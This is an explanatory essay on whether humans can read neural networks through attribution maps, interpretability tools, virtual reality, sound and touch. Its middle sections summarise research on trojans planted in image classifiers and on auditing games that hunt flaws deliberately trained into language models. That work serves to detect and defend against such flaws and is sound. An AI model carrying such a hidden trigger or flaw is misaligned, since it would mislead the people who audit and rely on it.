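Many real faults come from spurious cues, which are details that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data. One model that learned to detect hip fractures relied on which type of scanner had produced the image. Attribution maps, a popular tool for catching such faults, colour each part of an input by how much it affected the model's answer. Software calculates the maps from the network's internals, but the person sees only a coloured picture.

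Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With two of the three kinds of map, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for a model that relied on a spurious cue. With the third kind, both models got a median rating of 3.

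The testers saw a difference, but many were unsure what to do about it. Most said that the faulty model's maps failed to highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. The maps themselves were probably not the cause. In a separate check, the researchers trained a classifier on birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo, and the maps correctly highlighted the backgrounds.

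The testers were much firmer about a model trained on wrong labels. Their median ratings for it were 1, 2 and 1. They based these ratings overwhelmingly on the model's predictions, which they could have judged without any map. Since every tester saw maps, the study can't show how much the maps contributed to any of these ratings.

Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a comparison group that saw only predictions. They told only some of their 200 participants about possible spurious cues. About half the participants had trained a machine learning model before.

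The study compared three tools. SmoothGrad draws attribution maps. TCAV uses the network's activations to measure how sensitive an answer is to a concept the user supplies, such as "stripes". Influence functions identify the training examples that most affected an answer. The table gives the median rating for each tool, where 5 means "definitely" recommend.

| Tool | Sound model, not told of cues | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
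|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who used TCAV and knew about the possible cues rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the tools was effective when people didn't know what to look for, which is fair if "effective" means that people reject a bad model. But people using SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model one point below the sound one whether or not they knew about the possible cues, and people who saw only predictions did not. The tools seem to have made people a little warier, which might lead them to check the model again but wouldn't stop them from deploying it.

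Unknown cues are hard to find with these tools. If a model that reads X-rays relies on a hospital's tag in the corner, an attribution map can highlight the tag only on images that contain it, and TCAV can test for the tag only if somebody thinks to do so. Some cues, such as a blurred background, were hard to detect with either attribution maps or TCAV even when researchers knew about them.

Attribution maps also raised false alarms by highlighting the hospital tag in models that ignored it. *Feature salience* (2026) suggests a reason. It reports that, in two experiments using watermarks and differences in lightness, explanations depended on how salient a feature was, not on how informative it was for the task. A bold tag would then tend to show up on the map whether or not the model used it.

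False alarms matter because people learn from wrong explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews experiments in which incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, classify images less accurately. In one experiment, people identified architectural styles with help from an AI system that explained its answers in words. Those who got incorrect explanations did worse even when they later worked alone. The review adds that images are a lenient test because people's intuition can make up for a poor explanation. People have little intuition about a language model's activations, so wrong explanations of them could be harder to catch.

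### Finding triggers planted on purpose

In the studies of spurious cues, people had to decide whether anything was wrong. Working out what is wrong should be easier when you already know that something is. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting twelve trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a flaw that makes a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a certain trigger is present. For example, the researchers trained the network to label images containing a fork as cicadas. Four of the triggers were ordinary objects like the fork, four were small patches pasted onto the image, such as a smiley emoji, and four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin.

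Nine tools then generated pictures meant to reveal each trigger. Most of them adjust an image until the network gives the wrong answer. The researchers showed ten pictures per trigger to groups of 100 people, 1,000 in all, who picked the trigger from eight options. People using the best single tool were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. If people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it about 42% of the time. No tool helped much with the styles.

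Pictures of the network's inner neurons were less useful than pictures of its output. For each trigger, the researchers found the ten neurons in the second-to-last layer that did most to promote the wrong answer and generated a picture of what activated each one. Casper and colleagues suggest that networks recognise a trigger through a pattern across several neurons, and that looking at neurons one at a time also turns up much irrelevant material. This is what you would expect if features are in superposition. The more successful tools needed access to the internals for their calculations, but they showed people an input that set off the fault.

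*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition held a year later using the same benchmark. One entry beat the 49% record. In a harder challenge, entrants had to identify four secret triggers, all everyday objects, without a list of options. Across five entries, 15 of the 20 guesses were right, and two entries identified all four triggers.

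Both of those entries compared the faulty network with a clean one. Angus Nicolson, for example, had a language model list concepts, measured how sensitive each network was to each one, and looked for concepts that affected only the faulty network. This partly solves the problem of unknown cues, because a machine can test far more concepts than a person would think of. But it requires a clean network, which an auditor may not have.

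The competitors did much better than the online workers, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The competitors were researchers who could use any method they liked, and their task included no style triggers. Style triggers were still hard to find in the rest of the competition. Casper and colleagues warn that networks learn trojans as unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

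The equivalent test for a language model is an auditing game, in which investigators look for a flaw that someone deliberately trained into the model. In *AuditBench* (2026), the investigators are AI agents, and even they don't always effectively use a tool that produces accurate hypotheses. The quality testers had much the same difficulty with accurate attribution maps.

### Satisfying insight on a quarter of prompts

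Attribution graphs offer a much closer look at a language model than any of the tools above. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. In one example, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut that skips Texas.

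To test this account, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and turned on features for California, which they had found with a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas features have the role shown in the graph, because the model would be unlikely to give that answer if the account were wrong.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then showed only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A reviewer who wanted to understand one worrying answer would therefore probably not get a satisfying account of it. The estimate also depends on the researchers' own judgement of what counts as satisfying, and people's sense of having understood a feature is often unreliable.

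Experiments on the model are a better check, although some are weaker tests than they look. When researchers change features at one layer, the method guarantees that the effects on certain earlier features will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on whether the model's final output changes as predicted.

This takes a lot of skilled work. A researcher has to read the texts that activate each feature, label it, group related features, follow the main paths through the graph and then design experiments. Lindsey and colleagues say that their interface takes some time to learn. As a rough estimate, suppose a pruned graph has 300 features and a researcher spends 20 seconds on each, about as long as people took to make quick judgements of image features. Labelling alone would take 100 minutes. If only one graph in four gives a satisfying account, each such account would take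 nearly seven hours of labelling.

Software can do part of this work. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes manual analysis as the bottleneck and automates the grouping step. The program tests each feature on prompts that vary one concept at a time, then groups the features that behave alike. The post covers two questions about capital cities, which are among the best-understood cases, so it isn't clear how well the program would do on graphs that human experts can't interpret.

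Lindsey and colleagues report that their method can sometimes flag concerning steps in a model's reasoning that aren't clear from its answer, which is the kind of fault an overseer would most want to find. But these are case studies that the researchers picked because they worked, with no comparison group. They show that an expert with a graph can find such faults, but not how often someone without a graph would have found them too.

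### What ratings from students can show

Better software might reduce the work and let more people do it. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for finding and checking sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2, a family of Google language models. The user types in a concept, and the tool finds features whose machine-written labels have similar meanings.

The most useful part for catching mistakes is a chart that plots how strongly each text activates a feature against how well the text matches the feature's label. Texts that activate the feature but don't match its label stand out in one corner. In one example, a text about a factory strongly activated a feature labelled as being about plants, so the feature seemed to respond partly to the word "plant". A researcher who looked only at the label would have missed this.

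To evaluate ConceptViz, Li and colleagues recruited 12 computer science students who already knew something about sparse autoencoders. After 20 minutes of training, the students had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a concept of their own. They then rated ConceptViz on ten questions, and the average for each was between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5. Li and colleagues did not compare ConceptViz with another tool or report how many students found a suitable feature.

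Twelve people are enough to reveal problems with a design. One student noticed that the map of features didn't separate relevant features from irrelevant ones clearly enough. The map is a UMAP plot of the features' labels, so two features can appear close together because their labels are similar, even if the model uses them differently. But 12 people are too few for precise estimates. All of them said they would use the tool again, which would be fairly likely even if a tenth of all such students disliked it. A performance test with so few people wouldn't have settled much either. If 10 out of 12 people succeeded with the tool and 6 out of another 12 succeeded without it, the difference would not be statistically significant.

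*NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) reports a study with a larger sample, which compared its tool with six others. The tool, also called NeuroViz, animates the training of small networks, such as one that identifies species of iris from four measurements. In the study, 31 graduate students explored each of the seven tools for five to seven minutes. NeuroViz got the highest average usability score, 81 out of 100. This was significantly higher than the scores of four of the others, but not that of TensorFlow Playground, which came second with 78. NeuroViz also got the highest trust rating, and over 70% of the students said the visualizations had substantially increased their sense of how transparent training is.

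The researchers set no fixed tasks because they wanted to see how well each tool supported free exploration, so the results don't show whether anyone understood training better afterwards. The comparison was also uneven, because one of the other tools only displays a network's structure and two explain how finished language models work. Students who were interested in training therefore had a reason to prefer NeuroViz regardless of its quality.

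Usability ratings are still useful, because a tool that people hate using won't help them find faults. Trust ratings are harder to interpret, because a high rating is good only if the trust is deserved. The people pricing apartments reported more confidence in the clear model but did not use it any better.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes a stricter standard. It treats an explanation as information for making a decision and estimates how much it could improve on what people decide without it. The paper applied this standard to earlier experiments on judging the sentiment of reviews and found that nearly all the explanations added almost nothing. It recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack. For a tool like ConceptViz, the first step could be to ask people to find a feature for "negative emotions"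 using an ordinary list of labels. The second could be to check whether people using the tool choose features that better predict which new texts are about negative emotions.

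## Does virtual reality let people see more dimensions?

Nearly all the displays in these studies were flat. A virtual reality headset adds depth in two ways. It shows each eye the scene from a slightly different position, and the brain judges depth from the differences (stereoscopic vision). It also tracks the wearer's head and redraws the scene as the head moves, so near things shift more than distant ones. The scene fills much more of the wearer's view than a monitor does, and the wearer can turn, lean or walk to look at another part of the data.

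Virtual reality adds at most one spatial dimension. A headset can place a point using three numbers instead of two, but an activation in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 8,192. Colour, size and shape can show a few more dimensions, but they also work on a flat screen.

Adding depth to a display doesn't let people see proportionally more, because they see surfaces and can't see into a solid block. This limit undermines the argument, considered in *Evaluating Stereo and Motion Cues for Visualizing Information Nets in Three Dimensions* (Ware and Franck, 1996), that a display of 1,000 by 1,000 dots would hold a thousand times as many if it were also 1,000 deep. On a more pessimistic view, a second eye can at most double the information, and probably adds much less, because depth perception works only if the two eyes get very similar images.

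A third dimension reveals some relationships that are not visible in flat plots. When z is the product of two random signs x and y, as in the earlier example, a three-dimensional plot shows points in only four of a cube's eight corners. But it is hard to know which dimensions to plot, since there are about 92 billion ways to choose three out of 8,192.

Depth also reduces distortion but does not remove it. For 8,193 equally distant points, the 44-fold spread in distances on a page falls to about 9.6-fold in three dimensions, by the same argument with balls instead of discs.

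### Following lines through a tangle

Ware and Franck tested people on graphs, which are dots (nodes) joined by lines. Participants used a monitor with special glasses and head tracking, which gave them stereoscopic depth and a view that changed as they moved, but not a headset's wide field of view. A computer scattered nodes at random through a virtual box, joined some of them and coloured two red. Participants had to say whether a path of two lines connected the red nodes, and guessing would be right half the time.

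With each display, the error rate rose roughly in proportion to the number of nodes. The table gives the error rate at 100 nodes, estimated from the fitted lines, and how large a graph people could read at the same error rate, compared with the flat display. These figures come from an experiment with eleven people.

| Display | Errors at 100 nodes | Readable graph size |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 36.9% | 1.0 |
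| Stereoscopic depth only | 23.2% | 1.6 |
| Head movement only | 16.7% | 2.2 |
| Both | 12.3% | 3.0 |

The time people took depended much more on the graph's size than on the display. It rose to about 13 seconds at around 100 nodes and then levelled off, perhaps because people felt they had got all they could from the picture.

Most of this benefit doesn't require a headset. In another experiment, with 75 nodes and 100 lines, people made errors on 26% of trials with a flat picture. Stereoscopic depth alone reduced this to 15.4%, motion alone to an average of 11.4%, and both together to 7.5%. It made little difference whether the motion came from the viewer's head, a mouse or automatic rotation. Rotating the graph on an ordinary screen therefore gave about four-fifths of the improvement. People took longer when they controlled the motion themselves.

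Later displays did better. *Reevaluating Stereo and Motion Cues for Visualizing Graphs in Three Dimensions* (Ware and Mitchell, 2005) reported an order-of-magnitude increase over flat display. *Visualizing Graphs in Three Dimensions* described a similar study on a very high-resolution stereoscopic screen, which the researchers ran because earlier displays showed far less detail than the eye can resolve.

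The flat display in the 1996 experiments was a weak baseline, however. It showed the same random three-dimensional layout flattened onto a plane, whereas someone drawing a flat graph would move the nodes to reduce crossings. Ware and Franck acknowledge that some of the flattened paths were impossible to make out, and that randomly jiggling the nodes of a flat picture might have worked as well as depth. Their results show that depth and motion help people follow tangled lines, but not that a three-dimensional graph works better than a well-drawn flat one.

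In interpretability, the obvious use for depth is in displaying attribution graphs, because reading one largely means following lines. But a pruned attribution graph often has tens of thousands of edges, while the largest graph in the 1996 experiments had 291 nodes and 388 edges. Software can also highlight every path between two nodes that the reader clicks on, so the reader can do the experiments' task without depth.

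Some participants found the combination of stereoscopic depth and head tracking stressful. Ware and Franck attributed this partly to the difficulty of the task and partly to noisy tracking and occasional freezes, which can make viewers queasy because the brain expects the world to stay still. They thought better hardware would help.

### Clouds of points

Scatterplots gain much less from depth. In *Empirical Guidance on Scatterplot and Dimension Reduction Technique Choices*, Sedlmair, Munzner and Tory (2013) compared flat plots, three-dimensional plots that users could rotate on a desktop screen, and grids of flat plots. They applied four methods of dimension reduction, including PCA and t-SNE, to 75 datasets. Two trained coders each spent about 80 hours rating, from 1 to 5, how clearly each coloured group stood apart in the resulting 816 displays.

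When an analyst could choose among the four methods, a flat plot was good enough for 63 of the 75 datasets, meaning that no other display raised any group's rating by two points or more. A grid of flat plots helped with six datasets, the rotating plot helped with none, and no display showed the groups in the remaining six. When the analyst had to use PCA or one of two other methods, the rotating plot helped with three or four datasets. But 24 of the datasets contained interlocking groups that the researchers had designed to suit three dimensions, and t-SNE usually separated those groups in a flat plot.

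The coders' ratings agreed closely, but one coder tended to prefer the three-dimensional plots and the other the flat ones, so Sedlmair and colleagues left the preferences out of their analysis. The coders could also see from the colours which points belonged together, whereas someone exploring activations may have no groups to start from. Half the datasets had seven dimensions or fewer.

A headset might have changed the result by adding the stereoscopic depth that the rotating plots lacked. The change would probably have been small, because motion alone provided much of the benefit when people traced paths, but that may not apply to finding groups, which is a different task.

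Earlier studies that Sedlmair and colleagues review also favour flat plots. In one, people searched as well or better with a flat plot even when it captured only 50–70% as much of the variance as the three-dimensional one. In others, people using three-dimensional plots had trouble judging distances, lost their bearings, or couldn't see points hidden behind others. The main exception, a 1994 study, found limited evidence that depth helps with questions about three dimensions at once, but its dataset had only six points.

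These results make sense given the visual cues available. In a network diagram, lines lead the eye from one node to the next, and depth shows which of two crossing lines is in front. The separate points in a point cloud have no surfaces, so shading and shadows can't show how far away they are. Near points also hide far ones, perspective distorts the distances between them, and turning the cloud to see the hidden points takes time.

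### Can people learn to see a fourth dimension?

With practice, people might be able to see more than three dimensions. Calculating in four dimensions is easy. For example, the distance between two points is √(x² + y² + z² + w²), where each letter is the difference along one axis. But to display a four-dimensional object, software has to reduce it to fewer dimensions. It can project the object, as a photograph projects a scene onto paper, or show a series of three-dimensional slices.

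*Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020) describes a 2009 experiment by Ambinder and colleagues. Four adults saw the four-dimensional equivalent of a tetrahedron one slice at a time, as if walking through it along the fourth axis. They then judged the distance between two corners or the orientation of a surface, without being told whether they were right. Their answers accounted for between 29% and 81% of the variation in the true values.

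Judging distance is a lenient test of four-dimensional perception, though. If the differences along the four axes are independent and equally variable, someone who measured the three visible ones perfectly and ignored the fourth would still account for 75% of the variation in squared distance. The researchers did find that people's judgements also drew on the fourth dimension, but a person could estimate the visible length and the gap along the fourth axis separately and then combine them, without picturing a four-dimensional object. The researchers called the mental images primitive and short-lived.

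Ranxiao Frances Wang, one of Ambinder's co-authors, later asked three adults to judge hypervolume, the four-dimensional equivalent of volume. She chose hypervolume because it can't be reduced to a single length or angle. The participants' estimates correlated with the true values, but another researcher disputed whether the task required a four-dimensional representation. An object with a larger hypervolume may simply look bigger.

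People may also be able to find their way back through a four-dimensional maze without picturing it. In *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans*, Aflalo and Graziano (2008) had people travel through such a maze and then point back to the start. According to Ogmen and colleagues, the five participants used a flat display, with colours from red to blue marking their position on the fourth axis, and practised at home for up to an hour a day over several weeks. They became more accurate than two simulated models that used only three-dimensional reasoning. Wang objected that algebra would be enough, because a person could work out the way back from a running total of steps along each of the four axes. The Cognitive NeuroSystems Lab reports on its page *4D* that people easily learned landmarks in the lab's own four-dimensional environments. Landmarks can also guide a traveller who has no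 overall picture of the space.

In the largest of these experiments, Miwa and colleagues let 12 people explore a hypercube (a four-dimensional cube) for up to three hours by changing their point of view. Eight then reached at least 70% of the checkpoints on a route through four-dimensional space. In a second test, people saw several views of a hypercube with a different colour on each of its eight sides, and answered questions such as which colour was opposite green. Seven out of 12 did well. Opposite sides of a solid cube are never visible at the same time, so a person might be able to answer by remembering which colours never appeared together.

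*Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces* (2023) tested perception more directly. Students looked into a headset fixed to a table, saw two moving cubes or two moving hypercubes for up to three seconds, and chose the one that kept its shape. After the researchers excluded one student who scored close to chance, the other five were right 65% to 83% of the time, with no significant difference between cubes and hypercubes. When the same five wore the headset and could move their heads to change the view, they scored 90% to 100%, though by then they also had more practice.

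With five people, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that they were equally good at both. The false hypercubes also became distorted along ordinary directions, such as left to right, so viewers may have noticed the distortion without working out anything about the fourth dimension. The researchers call the ability "3 1/2 D perception" because they had no evidence that anyone fully experienced four dimensions.

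Whether people succeeded depends partly on the standard. In *What counts as the evidence for three-dimensional and four-dimensional spatial representations?*, Wang and Street (2013) argue that doing better than chance on new spatial problems is enough, however inaccurate the answers. That is reasonable for a psychologist studying what the brain can represent. Someone reading a model also needs accurate answers, and even a perfect sense of four dimensions would leave 8,188 of the activation's 8,192 dimensions unseen.

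### Neural networks in a headset

Inkarbekov, Monahan and Pearlmutter (2023), in *Visualization of AI Systems in Virtual Reality*, found 18 relevant works in a search up to January 2023, three of which were surveys. Judging by the review's summaries, only one of the other 15 compared virtual reality with a tool outside it. In that study, by VanHorn and Çobanoğlu, non-experts built more accurate image classifiers and fixed existing ones faster in virtual reality than with a drag-and-drop program. They also enjoyed it significantly more, which the researchers thought might partly explain the better results. The study favours virtual reality, but its participants were building networks, which is a different skill from working out what a trained network represents.

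Other evaluations were less demanding. Meissler and colleagues tried their system on 14 people, most of whom knew little about image networks. They found it easy to use and more fun than ordinary desktop displays, but the researchers left a proper comparison with a desktop version for future work. Queck and colleagues asked five people to think aloud as they used another system. They found it intuitive, but some couldn't work out how the input related to the network's feature maps, which show where in an image each detector responded.

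Most of the systems that displayed a neural network showed its architecture, meaning its layers and how they connect. The review lists feature maps for six of them, so these also showed some of what the network had computed. But a feature map is a flat picture, and viewing it in a virtual room doesn't add a dimension. The room mainly provides more space to arrange the layers and display the pictures.

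Linse and colleagues built a system that can display large image networks and used it to study how networks memorise training images. This use is closer to interpretability research than to a lesson for beginners. However, the software also runs on an ordinary screen, so the headset may not have contributed to the findings.

VanHorn, Zinn and Cobanoglu (2019) describe an earlier system in *Deep Learning Development Environment in Virtual Reality*. Users take layers from a virtual shelf, line them up by hand and press a button to train the network. Each layer then shows how one of its detectors responds to an image, and a panel shows 12 pictures for whichever layer the user last touched. The system leaves out the final "dense" layers, whose output is a plain list of numbers, because they are "not spatially intuitive". A language model's activation is also a plain list of numbers, so a designer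 would have to decide what each position in the room should stand for before a headset could help anyone read it.

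## Can sound or touch carry what the eye cannot?

A headset still sends everything through the eyes, but researchers could use hearing or touch instead. Sonification turns data into non-speech sound so that people can hear patterns in it. Sensory substitution is a broader term for delivering information through a different sense than usual, as Braille does for print. If hearing and touch each had their own capacity, a researcher could take in more by listening to some of a model's features while looking at others. But if all the senses share the same limited attention and working memory, a second sense would mainly help when the eyes are busy.

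### How numbers become sound

The most widely used sonification technique is parameter mapping, in which each quantity in the data controls one property of a sound (*SoniMet*, 2026). A designer might use pitch for a value, loudness for its importance, timbre (the quality that distinguishes a flute from a violin) for its category, and left or right for its position. Time usually replaces the horizontal axis, so a rising line becomes a rising pitch.

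Playing a raw activation this way wouldn't work. At ten notes a second, the 8,192 numbers for one layer and one token would take nearly 14 minutes. They also wouldn't form a tune, because their order is arbitrary. As with scatterplots, someone has to choose a few quantities to play first.

The mapping from curve to sound also affects what people hear. *Perceiving Slope and Acceleration* (2025) presents evidence for conveying steepness through tempo rather than jumps in pitch. A note sounds each time the curve has risen by a fixed amount, so the notes come quickly where the curve is steep and slowly where it is flat. The more obvious method is to sample the curve at regular intervals, which turns steep sections into large jumps in pitch. The test used five-second clips played only once, and most listeners were sighted students or others with some background in data analysis.

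One clear advantage of hearing over vision is that you don't have to face the source of a sound. *SoniMet* gives this as a reason to use sound for monitoring in operating theatres and aircraft, where people's eyes are often occupied. But people learn to read graphs from a young age, and they need training to recognise structure in a sequence of sounds.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Binary Pure-Tone Auditory Displays*, Mudd (1965) gave people tones as cues while they watched a set of instruments. The tones could vary in frequency, intensity, duration and direction, with two values of each. The cues shortened the search and made people spread their attention more evenly over the display, but tones that varied in three or four of these properties saved no more time than tones that varied in two.

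### Six properties of a sound

How much can one sound convey? In the 1956 paper on the limits of judgment and memory, Miller describes an experiment by Irwin Pollack and Lawrence Ficks that came close to finding out. They varied six properties of a tone: its frequency, its intensity, how often it was interrupted, the fraction of the time it was on, its total duration and where it came from. Each had five possible values, which makes

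5⁶ = 15,625 different sounds.

Listeners rated every sound on all six properties. Identifying one sound out of 15,625 would take 13.9 bits, but the listeners' ratings conveyed 7.2 bits, enough to tell about 150 sounds apart without error.

That is far better than the six or so pitches that people can identify when only pitch varies. But it averages 1.2 bits per property, slightly more than is needed to tell high from low, whereas pitch alone gives 2.5 bits. As properties are added, the total goes up and people judge each property less precisely. Even with just pitch and loudness, Pollack measured 3.1 bits, less than the 4.8 you get by adding the 2.5 for pitch alone to the 2.3 for loudness alone.

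A second test used eight properties with only two values each. Listeners got 6.9 bits out of a possible 8, or 86%, compared with 52% in the first test. It would therefore make sense for a designer playing a model's features as sound to use many properties, each showing only whether a feature is present, since listeners would mostly miss finer differences in strength. Miller suspected that people couldn't handle many more than ten properties, but had no evidence for this.

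Designers can also use several properties to show the same quantity. In a vision experiment that Miller cites, people got about 2.7 bits on average from an object's size, brightness or hue when only one of them varied. When all three varied together, so that any one was enough to identify the object, people got 4.1 bits. This redundancy makes a single quantity much easier to read, but it uses up properties that could have shown something else.

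Sound is still a slow way to read an activation. Even the 7,500-bit list of features for one activation would need more than 1,000 sounds at 7.2 bits each. At one sound per second, that would take over 17 minutes, and a listener would need longer because nobody could make six ratings in a second.

### Tests against graphs

*Accessible Fine-grained Data Representation via Spatial Audio* (2026) notes that earlier sonification studies have commonly tested coarse tasks, such as getting the gist of some data. Its own tasks, from easiest to hardest, are to say which of two numbers is greater, whether five numbers rise, fall or change direction, whether a number is positive or negative, and exactly which whole number from −10 to 10 a sound represents. The last task requires listeners to tell 21 levels apart, which is too many for pitch alone, and the paper's system also uses the direction a sound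 comes from.

The best recent comparison of sound with vision is *Effects of User Expertise on the Efficacy of Multimodal Presentations* (Hills, Gutwin and Brewster, 2026). The researchers asked 60 people to judge the difference between two values, choosing from twelve possible answers. In the visual version, a black bar appeared for a second and then a green bar appeared higher up. In the audio version, people heard middle C and then a note between 1 and 12 semitones above it. A third version combined the bars and the notes. People kept guessing until they were right, and the researchers recorded how many errors they made and how long they took.

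On average, people were as fast and as accurate with sound as with pictures. This result is less impressive because the researchers had made the pictures harder to read than an ordinary bar chart. To match the two notes, they removed the black bar before showing the green one, so people could not compare the bars side by side.

People did better still with the picture and sound together, but they always did that version last, after 120 scored trials of practice. Hills and colleagues therefore compared how much trained musicians and novices benefited. Adding sound to the picture helped musicians a lot and novices very little. Adding the picture to the sound helped novices a lot, while musicians made only 3.3% fewer errors, which practice could easily explain.

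Sound has also done better than pictures in a more complicated task. Hills and colleagues describe an earlier program called PROMUSE, which represented properties of protein structures with instruments such as slap bass, electric piano and trumpet. People were much more accurate with sound, or with sound and pictures together, than with pictures alone. Protein experts did much better than novices with pictures but only slightly better with sound, so skill at reading one kind of display did not carry over fully to the other. Other results they review are mixed. Adding sound to menus had little or no effect, and when people dragged files into folders in one experiment, they wasted time waiting for the chime to finish.

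These studies suggest that sound works for comparisons, trends and a handful of categories. They say little about patterns in hundreds of quantities.

### Listening to networks

Training is the stage of a network's development best suited to listening, because it unfolds over hours or weeks and researchers mostly want to know whether something has changed. In *Listening to the neural network gradient norms during training*, Perone turned the size of a network's gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the weights, into synthesised sound. A sudden jump in their size is often a sign of trouble. Perone argues that people are good at hearing small disturbances in rhythm and pitch. That is plausible, but the post is a simple demonstration and doesn't test whether listeners notice a failing run sooner than someone glancing at a chart.

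*Noise through to twos and sevens* (2025) is an audiovisual artwork from the University of Manchester, made from the data inside a network as it trained. It follows how the data gradually moves away from noise. Because it was made as art, judging it as a tool would be unfair.

Schuller and colleagues (2021) propose using sound to explain a finished system's decisions. They argue that people will need explanations from cars, robots and home assistants, and that sound can catch a user's attention in a way that pictures can't. This is a good argument for using sound to tell people that an explanation is available, but it doesn't show that the explanation itself should be a sound.

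The case for using sound is stronger when the network itself processes sound. In *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances* (2019), Soomro, Kanervisto and colleagues studied a network that recognises 35 spoken commands, such as "left" and "off". Using the method that produces synthetic images for vision networks, they adjusted random noise until the network classified it as a particular command, then converted the result into audio.

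The first attempts produced unnatural sounds. A second network, trained the same way, assigned them the same command only 7.6% of the time, so the sounds mostly exploited quirks of the first network. Soomro and colleagues then added a decoder, a network trained to produce speech, and adjusted its input instead of the sound itself. Agreement rose to 67.5%.

Soomro and colleagues played the sounds to online workers, who rated the clarity of each one from 1 (completely unclear) to 5. Sounds made from noise averaged above 1.5 for 23 of the 35 commands with the decoder, and for only one command without it. Those are low ratings, and the listeners had been told which word to expect. More importantly, nobody asked them to predict what the network would do with a new recording. The experiment measured audio quality, so it is still unknown whether listening to the sounds helps people understand the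 network.

### Earballs

Earballs, a system from *Deep Sensory Substitution* (Port, Kim and Patel, 2020), is the most direct attempt to convey a network's internal representation through sound. Port, Kim and Patel tested it on photographs of faces. A second network learns to turn the representation's whole list of numbers into a sound, rather than assigning pitch to one number and loudness to another.

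The process begins with FaceNet, a network that turns a photograph of a face into a list of 128 numbers. It is trained to produce lists that are close together for photographs of the same person and far apart for photographs of different people, so the information that matters is in the distances between lists.

A generator then turns each list into about one second of audio. It is trained alongside a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the generator's output from real recordings of English speech. Training adjusts the generator to make this harder, so its output gradually becomes more like speech. Port and colleagues chose speech because they thought people might be especially sensitive to it and find it easier to remember.

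On its own, this would give speech-like sounds that had little to do with how similar the faces were. So training also penalises the generator whenever the distances between sounds don't match the distances between faces. For each pair of faces in a batch, the penalty is proportional to

|a/A − b/B|,

where a is the distance between the two faces' lists, b is the distance between their sounds, and A and B are the average distances in the batch. Dividing by the averages means that only relative distances have to match. If one pair of faces is twice as far apart as another, its sounds should be too.

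That leaves the question of what "distance" between two sounds means. One version of Earballs simply compared the waveforms. The other compared the sounds' frequencies on the mel scale, which approximates how far apart people hear two pitches to be:

m = 1127 × ln(1 + f/700),

where f is the frequency in hertz. Going from 200 to 300 hertz is a step of about 119 mels, while going from 4,000 to 4,100 is a step of only 24, because the same difference is harder to hear at high frequencies.

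In both versions, the distances between sounds tracked the distances between faces almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.993, compared with 0.09 for a generator trained without the penalty.

People found it harder. Each listener heard three reference clips, made from photographs of three different people, and eight more clips made from other photographs of the same people. They had to say which reference each of the eight sounded most like. Listeners were right 66.7% of the time with either version of Earballs, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing.

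But listeners also scored 56.7% with the generator trained without the penalty, so most of the improvement over guessing didn't come from preserving distances, the paper's main idea. Nine people tested one version of Earballs, six tested the other and six tested the comparison, with eight answers each, so the ten-point difference could easily be due to chance. The faces were also easier than average, because Port and colleagues discarded about 68% of the tests they generated, in which FaceNet's own lists didn't separate the three people cleanly enough.

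If the errors were spread evenly over the two wrong answers, an accuracy of two-thirds among three options conveys about a third of a bit per clip. That is a tiny part of the information in a list of 128 numbers. But the participants had almost no practice, and Port and colleagues expected users to need a long time to learn such a system. In a rough memory test, people heard one clip three times and had to pick it out about 30 seconds later. Seven of the nine people who used the mel version succeeded, as did everyone else.

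In principle, the same method could play a language model's activations as sound, since it works with any lists of numbers as long as the distances between the lists are meaningful. The signal has plenty of room because one clip has 16,384 samples, twice as many as there are numbers in an activation of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. As with the optic nerve, the capacity of the channel into the brain doesn't limit the reader.

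If high-dimensional activations are almost equally far apart, though, a translation that preserved those distances would make every clip sound about equally different from every other. Training the generator harder to preserve distances also degraded the audio from a single clear speaker to a noisy chorus and finally to plain noise. A listener who could tell that two activations were alike would still have to learn what each meant.

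### Through the skin

Touch has a similar capacity to hearing when only one property of the signal varies. Miller reports that Frank Geldard put vibrators on people's chests and found that a good observer could identify about four intensities, five durations and seven locations. If people could judge all three at once without losing precision, they could distinguish 4 × 5 × 7 = 140 vibrations, or 7.1 bits. Pollack and Ficks's results suggest they would distinguish fewer.

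Geldard later built an alphabet out of vibrations, described in *Adventures in Tactile Literacy* (1957). The alphabet combined three intensities, three durations and five locations into 45 symbols, and one trained reader could follow about 38 words a minute. At 1 bit per character, that is roughly 3 bits per second.

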